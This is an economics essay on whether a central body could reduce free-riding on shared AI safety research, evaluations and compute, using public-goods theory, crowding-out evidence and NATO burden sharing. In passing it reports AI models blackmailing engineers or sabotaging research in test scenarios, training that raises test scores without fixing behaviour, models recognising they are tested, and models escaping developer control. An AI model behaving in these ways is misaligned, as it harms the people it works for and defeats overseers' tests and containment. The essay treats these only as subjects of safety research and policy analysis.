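# Can a central body reduce free-riding on shared AI safety resources?

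## The shared resources and the question

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of this work produces things that several organisations can use. A training technique that makes one company's model better behaved may do the same for a competitor's, and a test that one government pays for can inform every other government whose citizens use the tested model. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to let somebody else pay. If enough of them do so, less safety work gets done than they would all have liked.

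Free-riding means benefiting from a shared resource while contributing less than one would under a fair or efficient arrangement. One proposed solution is a central body, a single national or international organisation with authority to collect, pool or allocate contributions. Whether such a body can get more safety work done depends heavily on the resource. The three that matter here are safety research, the infrastructure for evaluating models, and computing power set aside for safety work.

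### Three shared resources

A good example of shared research is a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop a model from blackmailing engineers or sabotaging research when a fictional scenario gave it a motive to. The obvious approach, training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down similar temptations, only cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Better-written transcripts, and more of them, brought it down to about 1%. A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did just as well. The researchers published the six steps for making the data and tested which ones matter. Without the last step, in which the model rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles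 for Claude, the rate rises back to 19%. Competitors can learn all of this for free by reading the paper.

Competitors do use safety methods that others publish. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published "constitutional AI", a technique in which a model's training feedback comes from an AI that judges answers against written principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it two years later, with its own model as the judge, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the method with "notable alignment effects" and better scores on subjective evaluations. Free-riding depends on how much a company gives back overall, so this example alone doesn't show that DeepSeek is a free-rider. Publication is meant to let others use a method without paying for it, and DeepSeek published a long account of its own methods in return.

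The evaluation infrastructure consists of tests, the software that runs them, and the results. A test suite for dangerous capabilities is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. One task might be to find and exploit a software flaw, and another to correct the mistakes in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus. Other suites measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page describes a suite with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, including whether a system deceives or seeks power.

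That suite came out of research done on a computing cluster, the third kind of resource. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster that outside researchers can use for free, since safety research often needs large models and most academics cannot afford to run them. The cluster is small, and its documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 80 Nvidia A100 chips, down from 256 in an older description. The Center also now takes new outside applications only from people who hold AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy.

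### Which kind of good each one is

Economists sort goods into four kinds using two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if it is possible to keep people from using it. Reiss (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, traces the idea of rivalry to a 1954 paper by Paul Samuelson and the idea of excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959.

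| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a grain of rice; an hour on a computing cluster | Club good: a film in a cinema; unpublished test results |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea; to some extent, a published test | Public good: national defence; a published alignment method |

Computing time is the clearest case. A chip running one team's experiment cannot run another's, and the operator decides who gets access. Under the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Policies*, researchers may work only on projects the Center has approved, and they face suspension if they work on anything else. Jobs stop after 48 hours unless staff agree to a longer run. The scheduling software delays jobs that need many chips, and in the weeks before conference deadlines it may be impossible to reserve any. Computing time is therefore not a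 public good. A cluster operator can easily exclude people who don't pay, but it is harder to find someone to pay for researchers who can't.

A published finding, by contrast, is close to a public good. DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI did not limit Anthropic's use of it, and nobody could have prevented DeepSeek from using it once the paper was out. But a finding is not fully a public good, because applying it takes chips and skilled staff. Reiss similarly says that the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while any particular steam engine is rival and excludable.

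Before publication, a finding is a club good, and so are the results of a test that a developer runs on its own unreleased model. One person can use the results without making them less useful to others, but whoever holds them chooses who sees them. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists two commercial reasons developers may have for withholding results: a safety finding that also improves capabilities would let competitors improve their models without doing the research, and a laboratory may wait to publish until the public cares more about safety and the reputational reward is larger.

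Published tests only partly fit the definition of a public good. Anyone can run them, and one run does not interfere with another, but a test measures something only as long as developers don't train on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios much like the test improved its score without improving its behaviour in separate audits, and they warn that this makes misalignment harder to detect. Every developer that trains this way, on purpose or by accident, uses up some of the test's value for everyone who relies on the scores, which makes a published test a little like a fishery. Testers therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some tasks secret, which turns those tasks into a club good.

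So a resource can change category, often because somebody decides to change it. Reiss gives the example of radio broadcasts, which were a public good until digital technology made it possible to exclude listeners who had not paid. A central body that can require or forbid publication has some control over which kind of good it is dealing with.

### AI safety as a global public good

Public discussion usually skips these distinctions and calls AI safety as a whole a global public good, meaning that its benefits reach every country. Chinese and Western scientists did so in a joint statement from Venice in September 2024, which Gardels reprints at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest examination of the idea. Its sixteen authors come from universities and policy institutes in several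 countries, including China.

They argue that the label fits because the risks of advanced AI cross borders, so protection against them does too, and no one can confine it to the country or company that paid for it. In their account, a developer bears the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Companies, states and research institutions can all see that they will gain from what others spend, so together they spend less than would be best for everyone.

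Blomquist and colleagues also caution that computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent are "both rivalrous and excludable", which matters more for the design of institutions than the label does. The same can hold for technical standards and the expertise needed to apply them. Safety itself and much of the knowledge that research produces have the character of public goods. But a central body cannot buy safety directly. It buys researchers, chips and tests, most of which are ordinary private goods that other buyers also want.

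They also argue that safety work is often hard to separate from capability work. A better understanding of a model's internal workings helps both those who oversee it and those who want to make it stronger. A state may therefore keep a safety tool to itself for fear of helping a competitor, even where sharing it would make everyone safer. In their view, some work can be separated cleanly, such as testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms, but alignment research mostly cannot. The DeepSeek case fits this worry fairly well, since the borrowed alignment method also improved the product.

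Another problem is that describing safety as everyone's task may reduce the responsibility placed on the handful of companies and states that build the most capable models. The label could also reduce private spending. If companies expect that they will have to pay for research and give away the results, some will do less of it. This last objection seems to me the strongest of the three on free-riding, because it implies that requiring companies to share research without funding it could leave less research to share.

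### Free-riding and racing

Racing also leaves the world with too little safety, but it differs from free-riding. A free-rider leaves shared safety work to others, while a racer cuts its own safety work to get ahead. A small developer far behind the leaders is free-riding but not racing if it copies published alignment methods and contributes nothing. A leading developer could pay its full share into a common research fund and still race by rushing out a model after a week of testing.

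The literature does not always separate failing to contribute resources from failing to show restraint. Cullity (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, counts both as free rider problems, with a polluting factory as an example of the second. Paying for safety research is a contribution of resources, and slowing down is a form of restraint. Separating them is useful because a remedy for one may not fix the other.

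*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is below the firms' top speed and does not depend on what they do. When the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the level of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may rise as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

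Nobody in this model can free-ride on safety research, because nobody pays for it, but firms still race. If two firms start level with each other and with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both race forever than when both keep pace with safety. Keeping pace is worth more to both firms once the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds that difference. For example, if safety moves at half of top speed (g = 0.5) and joint racing would raise profits by 4% a year (α − β = 0.04), the threshold is a risk of 2% a year.

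Yet a risk above that line does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern that neither firm can gain by abandoning alone. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so two firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to end. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress widens the range in which restraint can hold. But in the version where risk rises in proportion to the gap, even safety progress close to the firms' top speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

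Joint safety research may well help by raising g, but in this model it can't be relied on to end the race between developers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) is more hopeful, presenting such research as a way for the leading developers to avoid a race to the bottom. Shared testing might also help, because outside testers with access to unreleased models could shorten the time that firms can hide their latest capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide them for a time.

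Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Their main result, reported in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter. A firm that can credibly commit to going slower should lead the others to slow down too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a similar trade-off between safety measures and progress at home, particularly if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable measures.

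### What a central body could be, and what would count as success

A central body could take four forms. A national agency is part of one country's government and can tax or compel firms in that country. An industry self-regulator is an organisation that developers set up and pay for, with rules that bind its members. An intergovernmental organisation is one that several states create, usually by treaty, and it depends on them for its money and powers. A joint laboratory pools its members' money and staff to produce the research, tests or computing itself.

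Real proposals mix these. The Venice scientists wanted an international body to bring together national safety authorities. They also wanted independent research funds that would eventually grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers compulsory insurance through a mutual, an insurer that the AI firms would own together. The state would in effect force the firms into a joint venture on safety research.

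A central body, whatever its form, succeeds if it increases the supply of the shared resource, and it can split the bill more fairly without doing so. Suppose one developer spends $10 million a year on safety research that its competitor also uses, and the competitor spends nothing. If a central body then bills each of them $5 million a year for a common programme, and the first developer closes its own, the split is fair but the amount of research is unchanged.

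A public good can also be supplied despite free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a powerful state may have so much at stake that it pays for the good whatever others do, a situation the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. A central body could reasonably argue that it is fair to make the others pay, but their payments would add to the supply only if the powerful state did not cut its own spending by the same amount.

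The comparison also has to be made against what would have happened without the body. It has to count findings that others can use, tests on models that would otherwise have gone untested, and chip-hours for safety researchers who would otherwise have had none. Money alone is a poor measure. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability in safety terms, and a body that counted only dollars would give them another reason to do this.

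## Why contributors give too little

In the example of the two developers, the central body billed both for a common programme, and the developer that had been paying for its own programme closed it. Economic theory suggests this is roughly what to expect when a central body's bills are small compared with what contributors already give.

### What four developers would pay for

Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper, the source of the idea of rivalry, also set out how much of a public good there should be. Everyone can use the whole of it, so one more unit is worth the sum of what it is worth to each user. The supply is efficient when that sum equals the cost of one more unit:

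MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the first user's marginal benefit, the most that user would pay for one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of producing it. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) compares this condition with what alliance members do when each pursues its own interest. Each member pays until its own marginal benefit equals MC, ignoring everyone else's benefit. The alliance therefore ends up with too little of the good as long as its members would still value more of it.

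Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, can all use the results of a shared research pool. Let G be the amount spent on the pool, in millions of dollars. Each developer values the pool at b × ln(G) million dollars, where b is 40 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. The natural logarithm, ln, gives the research diminishing returns. An extra dollar in the pool is worth b/G dollars to a developer, and this amount falls as the pool grows.

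A keeps paying until 40/G = 1, so it stops at G = 40. Another dollar would then be worth 75 cents to B, 50 cents to C and 25 cents to D, so none of them will spend one. In equilibrium, A pays the whole $40 million and the others pay nothing.

But a further dollar would be worth $2.50 to the four developers together. By Samuelson's condition, the pool should grow until 100/G = 1, which means G = 100. The extra $60 million of research would be worth about $92 million to the developers. The shortfall is larger if the public also gains from safer models, because this calculation counts only the developers' gains.

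B, C and D would like a bigger pool, and they may take the risks of AI as seriously as A does, but the price deters them. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore thought that moral appeals to small contributors would probably fail, and recommended changing the incentives instead.

### A levy that adds no research

Suppose a central body with penalties strong enough to make developers pay collects $5 million from each and puts the $20 million into the pool. A still wants a pool of $40 million, so it cuts its voluntary gift from $40 million to $20 million, and the total doesn't change.

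| | Value of one more dollar when G = 40 | Pays with no levy | Pays with a levy of 5 each | Pays with a levy of 25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (b = 40) | $1.00 | 40 | 25 (levy 5, gift 20) | 25 |
| B (b = 30) | $0.75 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| C (b = 20) | $0.50 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| D (b = 10) | $0.25 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Pool (G) | | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The levy has moved $15 million of the cost from A to the others. That may be fairer, but it funds no additional research. The pool grows only when the levy brings in more than $40 million, because by then A has no gift left to cut. A levy of $12 million each, for instance, raises $48 million but adds only $8 million to the pool.

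At $25 million each, the pool reaches its efficient size, but C and D are worse off than when they were free-riding. Each pays $25 million for a larger pool that is worth only about $18 million more to C and $9 million more to D. Billing the four in proportion to their benefits, at $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, would still leave B, C and D slightly worse off, because they used to get the first $40 million of the pool for free. B, for example, would pay $30 million for an improvement worth about $27.5 million.

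All four do gain if A keeps paying for the first 40 and they split only the additional 60 in those proportions. A then pays 24 more, B pays 18, C pays 12 and D pays 6, and each gets a benefit worth about 1.5 times its extra payment. A central body that needs its members' consent may therefore have to accept a split that still looks unfair to the largest contributor.

### The neutrality theorem

The failure of the small levy is close to a general result. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, found that moving income between contributors to a public good does not change the total amount provided. Each contributor balances spending on the public good against spending on everything else, so what they spend on everything else depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good. Adding up the contributors' budgets then gives one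 equation for that total, which includes their combined income but not their individual incomes. When a dollar moves from one contributor to another, the first gives a dollar less and the second gives a dollar more, even if their tastes differ.

A levy on contributors works the same way if the body spends it on the good they already pay for. They cut their gifts by a dollar for each dollar of levy, which is complete crowding out. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, generalised Warr's result and proved that under weak assumptions there is only one equilibrium, so contributors cannot settle into a better one.

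The theorem assumes that everyone the body takes money from was already contributing and loses no more than they were giving. It also assumes that contributors care about the total and not about who supplied it, and that they treat prices and one another's gifts as fixed. Warr's proof covers only one privately funded public good at a time.

B, C and D were giving nothing, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover the example. The levy has no effect there because A wants a pool of 40 however rich it is, whereas most buyers want more of a good when they have more money. The levy on the others saves A $15 million, and if A put a tenth of that into research, the pool would grow by $1.5 million. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, find a similar pattern when contributors don't know one another's incomes. Taxing those who never give, or who give only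 sometimes, raises the supply by less than the tax brings in, and taxing steady givers adds nothing. In one of their examples, a tax proportional to income reduces the total because it makes givers' incomes less variable, and they then give less on average. That is a special case, but many levies on companies are a percentage of revenue.

The size of the levy matters more than any of these refinements. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, point out that neutrality breaks down once some people's taxes exceed what they would have given voluntarily. They regard this as more than a technicality because voluntary supply in a large economy falls far short of the efficient amount. A government that taxed enough to approach that amount would be well past the point where givers could offset the tax by giving less.

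How the central body uses the money also matters. In one of Andreoni and Bergstrom's models, the government subsidises voluntary gifts instead of buying the good itself, and the supply always rises with the rate of subsidy. Suppose the central body refunds half of each developer's payment into the pool and bills all four developers equally for the refunds. An extra dollar of research then costs A 62.5 cents, which is 50 cents after the refund plus 12.5 cents for its quarter of the bill. A therefore wants a pool of $40 million/0.625, or $64 million. The refunds total $32 million, or $8 million from each developer. If the body had put the same $32 million into the pool itself, A would have cut its gift and the pool would have stayed at $40 million.

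The subsidy works only if the bills depend on the refunds. If the body fixes the bills in advance and spends what remains after refunds on research, each dollar refunded to A reduces the body's research spending by a dollar. A then pays the full price again, and the pool goes back to 40. Andreoni and Bergstrom prove a general version of this result for taxes no larger than people's original gifts.

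### When contributors care about their own gift

The assumption that people care only about the total is doubtful. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) suggests that donors also respond to social pressure and guilt, or want a "warm glow" from giving. A tax gives them less of that glow than a gift of the same size, so they cut their gifts by less than the tax, and crowding out is incomplete.

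Danger can have a similar effect. Olson and Zeckhauser note that in an all-out war a country may want as much defence as it can get, and will not cut back when an ally does more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. Developers that thought a catastrophe was close might treat safety research the same way.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on the relative prices of other goods. This could matter for AI if a handful of companies hire enough safety researchers to change the market salary, though nobody should expect it to turn a small levy into a large increase in research.

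### How much crowding out there is in practice

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the theory under favourable laboratory conditions. He put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens per round to keep or put into a common fund. The payoffs were set so that the equilibrium was for each student to contribute three tokens, while the group did best if each contributed six. In some groups, each student had to contribute at least two tokens. This should not have changed total contributions, because self-interested players would have added one more token to reach three.

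Counting the tax, the taxed students contributed 0.57 tokens more than the untaxed ones. Smaller gifts offset 71.5% of the tax, and the rest increased the fund. In the last round each group played together, the offset rose to 84%. The theory's prediction of complete crowding out was wrong but not very far off.

*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* tested Warr's theorem directly, and its results came closer to the prediction. When income was moved between members of a group without warning, the group's total giving did not change, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts. How much warm glow explains is also in some doubt. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that it was weak in their experiment and that concern for the result accounted for most of the giving. They also found less crowding out when other people's giving was already high. If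 that holds for companies, a central body would lose the most to crowding out when the pool is small, which is when it would be most needed.

Evidence from real charities is less consistent. Andreoni's 1993 paper lists earlier estimates of crowding out of 5%, 13% and 28%. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* summarises a much larger study, of more than 8,000 US charities, that found about 75%. Related work on social services and arts organisations found that charities with more government money put less effort into fundraising, so some of the fall in donations may be due to reduced fundraising rather than donors' reactions to the grants.

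*Government support and charitable donations* (2017) pools the literature and finds that the estimated effect of government support on private giving depends mostly on the research method. An extra dollar of government support is associated with a 64-cent fall in private giving in experiments, but a 6-cent rise in data from outside the laboratory.

The experiments isolate cause and effect better, since governments outside the laboratory may choose to fund causes that are already becoming popular with donors. But donors to real charities also learn from a grant that a charity is worth supporting, whereas the students had already been shown the fund's payoffs. Unlike either group, AI developers have specialists who follow what others publish, so they would probably notice a new public programme faster than the average donor and adjust to it more precisely.

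### Privileged groups

In the example, free-riding does not reduce the supply to zero, because A has enough at stake to pay for some research alone. Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* calls a group privileged when at least one member is in this position. A privileged group gets some of the good without a central body, but it doesn't usually get enough. Here, A's 40 is less than half of the efficient 100.

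The size of the pool depends on how unequal the developers are. If all four were the same size, each with b = 25, the efficient pool would still be 100, but each would stop paying once the pool reached 25. The pool is larger when one developer is much larger than the others, though that developer then pays for almost all of it.

Olson and Zeckhauser call this disproportionality. They illustrate it with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which are alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the people and twice the income. If Big Atlantis spends twice as much on a common defence, the split can't last, even though it looks fair. One more unit of defence costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis, so either Big Atlantis will want to spend more or Little Atlantis will want to spend less.

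The larger country also cannot easily threaten its ally into paying more. It would suffer more than its ally if it stopped paying, and it has less to gain from winning the argument, since a small ally can add only a small force. A is in the same position, because B knows that A needs the research and will not stop paying for it just to punish B.

Olson and Zeckhauser propose, as one remedy, that the smaller members unite. If B, C and D decided as one company, they would value the pool at 60 × ln(G) and would pay for a pool of 60. A would then be the free-rider. The extra research would be worth only about $24 million to the three of them, against a bill of $60 million, so they would lose by merging for this purpose. A union would increase the supply and benefit the largest member, but somebody would have to compensate the smaller members for joining.

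### The NATO evidence

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). If defence is a public good for the allies, larger economies should spend a larger share of their income on it. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. That is statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test, but 14 countries is a small sample. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, had the second-highest share at 7.7%, but Olson and Zeckhauser point out that it was using troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola.

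Olson and Zeckhauser looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies did better at paying their assessed contributions, which the organisation sets by formula, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.77 in one data set, which was statistically significant, and 0.44 in another, which was not. They suggest that aid also serves donors' private interests, for example in their former colonies.

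Their most useful comparison for a central body is between two kinds of NATO spending. Each ally paid the full cost of its own troops, but for shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, the allies negotiated percentages and each paid its percentage of every addition. In the 1960 figures, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military spending, but it paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Across the alliance, members with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on infrastructure (a correlation of −0.54).

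This is what the theory predicts. If A pays 40% of each additional dollar of research, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, all four will want a pool of exactly 100. But the NATO case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the smaller allies may have paid more because they benefited more. Infrastructure was also a tiny part of total defence spending, so paying a generous share was a cheap way to gain prestige.

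*The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO* (Oneal, 1990) found that the size of an economy explained much of the variation in defence burdens early in the Cold War, but that this link later faded until it was no longer significant. Oneal attributes the change to Greece, Turkey and Portugal increasingly spending on their own national aims, and to closer cooperation among the other European allies. Both explanations fit the broader theory, since private benefits and cooperation should each reduce free-riding. But a theory that can explain both the link and its disappearance is hard to test, and the NATO record is better evidence that free-riding is possible than that it is inevitable.

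### Are the leading AI developers a privileged group?

There is a reasonable case that the leading AI companies gain enough from safety work to pay for some of it themselves, even when competitors benefit too. A few companies build the most capable models, they are rich, and much of their safety work protects their own products. A company whose model blackmails people or sabotages their work will lose customers, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to pay for the training research described earlier, even though competitors can now copy it. Safety work may also help a company recruit, avoid lawsuits and satisfy regulators.

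Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to states. They give the example of a great power enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and protect its technological lead. They add that powers acting alone may still provoke one another into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

Private reasons to fund safety make the free-riding problem smaller, but they don't guarantee that a central body's money will add much. Suppose that A gets an additional benefit of 10 × ln(g) from its own spending, g, because its researchers learn things that help its products. With no levy, it now spends $50 million instead of $40 million. When the central body levies $5 million from each developer, $20 million in total, A cuts its gift to about $36 million and the pool rises to only about $56 million, so roughly 72% of the levy is still crowded out. If A's private benefit were instead a flat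 20 cents on each dollar it spent, it would also start at $50 million but would cut its gift by the full amount of the levy.

Companies' private incentives to do safety work also apply to some kinds of work much more than others. A developer gains directly from research that makes its model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It gains far less from a method for testing competitors' models, or from research on harms that would fall mostly on people who are not its customers. Reputation is a mixed incentive. It rewards work that the public can see, and companies partly share it, since an accident at one may turn people against all of them. Each company therefore has a reason to hope that the others will pay to prevent accidents.

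The case for a privileged group also depends on how the industry develops. A company that pulls far ahead will have more to lose and may fund more safety research on its own, as A does. But if several companies of similar size share the lead, each may wait for the others, as in the version of the example where the pool shrinks to 25. The leading developers' research budgets, not the theory, would show how much they actually spend. The theory does suggest that a central body should first fund work with little private return, because there are few voluntary contributions to crowd out. If it funds work that developers would have paid for anyway, they will probably cut back.

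## How the kind of resource changes the problem

In the four-developer example, every dollar added a dollar to the research pool, whoever paid it. Contributions to other shared resources combine differently. A central body that misjudges how they combine can spend its whole budget without improving the resource.

### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

An aggregation rule describes how separate contributions combine into a total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three such rules in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, the rule is the sum. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest effort. If there are several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best effort.

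Suppose three contributors make efforts of 10, 6 and 2. The level of the shared resource is 18 if it depends on the sum of their efforts, 10 if it depends on the best effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest. A central body has 6 more units to spend.

| How the body spends its 6 units | Resulting efforts | Sum | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10, 6, 2 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
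| All on the strongest | 16, 6, 2 | 24 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 on each | 12, 8, 4 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 on the weakest, 1 on the middle one | 10, 7, 7 | 24 | 10 | 7 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who gets the money. Under best effort, the strongest contributor should get all of it, and under weakest effort it must go to the weakest contributors. An equal split may be the easiest for members to agree on, but it is a poor choice under best effort and weakest effort.

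The economist Scott Barrett used these rules to explain why countries supply some global public goods and not others, first in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and then in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Polio involves two of the rules. One country was enough to produce the vaccines, since a US charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both. Eradication needs every country, because the disease can spread again from anywhere it survives. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) points out that weakest-effort goods give each country a reason to care about the stability of all the others.

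### How contributors respond

The table assumes that contributors don't change their efforts when the central body spends money, but crowding out makes that doubtful. In Varian's model, each contributor weighs the cost of its effort against what it gains if the system works. Under best effort, as in the four developers' research pool, the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Under weakest effort, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing contributor, so they all do the same amount. That amount could be anything from zero to the most the least willing contributor would do, although Varian expects them to settle at that maximum.

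Suppose three contributors would provide at most 10, 6 and 2 units of effort. Under best effort, the first provides 10 and the others provide nothing. If a central body with 6 units to spend puts them into a separate project, the best effort is still 10. If it gives them to the leader without conditions, the leader can cut its own effort to 4, which leaves the best effort at 10. To raise the best effort, the body has to either outspend the leader or require the leader to maintain its own effort in return for the money.

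Under weakest effort, all three contributors start at 2, because anything more would be wasted. The body can offer 5 units to the least willing contributor and 1 to the middle one if they contribute 2 and 6 of their own. The strongest will then raise its effort to 7 without any payment. The contributors' own effort rises from a total of 6 to 15, so the body's payments increase it instead of crowding it out.

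Laboratory evidence supports the general pattern. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute one after another and found the least free-riding under weakest effort and the most under best effort.

Eradicating smallpox was harder than this suggests. The benefits were worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, against roughly $100 million in international assistance over about ten years. The United States alone stood to gain about $150 million a year, more than the entire cost of that assistance. But some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease without help. Members of the World Health Organization were required to pay about a third of the assistance, and the rest depended on bilateral aid and voluntary gifts, which came in slowly even when the disease survived only in the Horn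 of Africa. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign very nearly failed. Aid for countries that lag behind is itself a shared good, funded by the sum of donors' gifts, so each donor can wait for the others to pay.

### Research

A safety problem needs solving only once. If one team finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its operators, ten weaker methods from other teams add little. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2016) therefore classes the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent system and giving it the right values as "best effort". Grace compares them to defending the Earth against asteroids, which a single country may find worth paying for. Grace assumes that governments lead AI development, and expects them to make a serious attempt at these problems if they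 are not racing. Blomquist and colleagues put formal verification in the same category. This is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification.

According to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, one country will probably supply an all-or-nothing good if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. If only the combined benefits exceed the cost, countries need to agree on shares, as they did for the physics laboratory CERN. The United States stood to gain enough from polio vaccines to justify paying the full cost, but for many tropical diseases, no rich country would gain enough from a vaccine to do the same. In AI, the nearest equivalent to those tropical disease vaccines is probably research on harms to people who are not developers' customers.

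Under best effort, a central body should fund one strong project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes something like this, an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. The idea is similar to the joint laboratories mentioned earlier.

Nobody knows in advance which project will turn out best. Suppose a central body can fund one team with a 30% chance of solving a problem, or split the same money between three teams with independent approaches. Splitting is better if each smaller team has more than about an 11% chance. At 15% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. Concentrating the money therefore makes most sense where small projects are nearly useless, as with experiments that need very large models. Much safety research also advances in small steps that build on one another, so its value is closer to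 the sum of all contributions than to the value of the best one.

### Testing

Test coverage is closer to a sum of everyone's contributions, because each check of a model for a particular risk leaves one fewer combination to check. No single tester can check them all. A central body should therefore collect from everyone who benefits, though its levies may crowd out testing that members already pay for.

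The contributions add up only if testers do different work. Suppose three institutes can check 10, 6 and 2 combinations. If they divide the list between them, they cover 18. If each starts with the most alarming combinations, the two smaller programmes repeat part of the largest one's work, and all three together cover only 10. A central body could therefore add 8 just by assigning the work. Some duplication is still worthwhile, since a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

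Blomquist and colleagues apply the sum rule to developing common standards for safety assessment, which they compare to controlling ozone-destroying chemicals. The rule fits standards less well than it fits test coverage. Barrett's book puts standards in a separate category, coordination, where the aim is for everyone to do the same thing. A standard becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, but three competing standards may be worse than one.

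Designing a test also differs from running it, because design depends on the best single effort, while running it everywhere depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Until somebody invents good ones, running the old tests on more models may add little real coverage.

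### Containment

A single theft of a dangerous model, or a single escape from its developer's control, could cause a catastrophe, so containment is close to a weakest-effort problem. Theft fits this rule best because a thief can choose the target. If three developers hold equally capable models, excellent security at two of them makes the third more attractive. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries, and recommend basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

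More developers make the problem worse. Varian shows that when contributors' costs of effort differ, a weakest-effort system becomes less reliable as more contributors join. Its reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost of effort is very high.

Accidental escapes fit the weakest-effort rule less well, since they can happen at any developer. Suppose three developers have independent yearly escape risks of 10%, 2% and 1%. The chance of at least one escape is 12.7%. Halving the worst developer's risk lowers this to 7.8%, while halving the best developer's risk lowers it only to 12.2%. A central body should still start with the worst developer, but improvements at the best one also reduce the overall risk, which they would not do under a strict weakest-effort rule.

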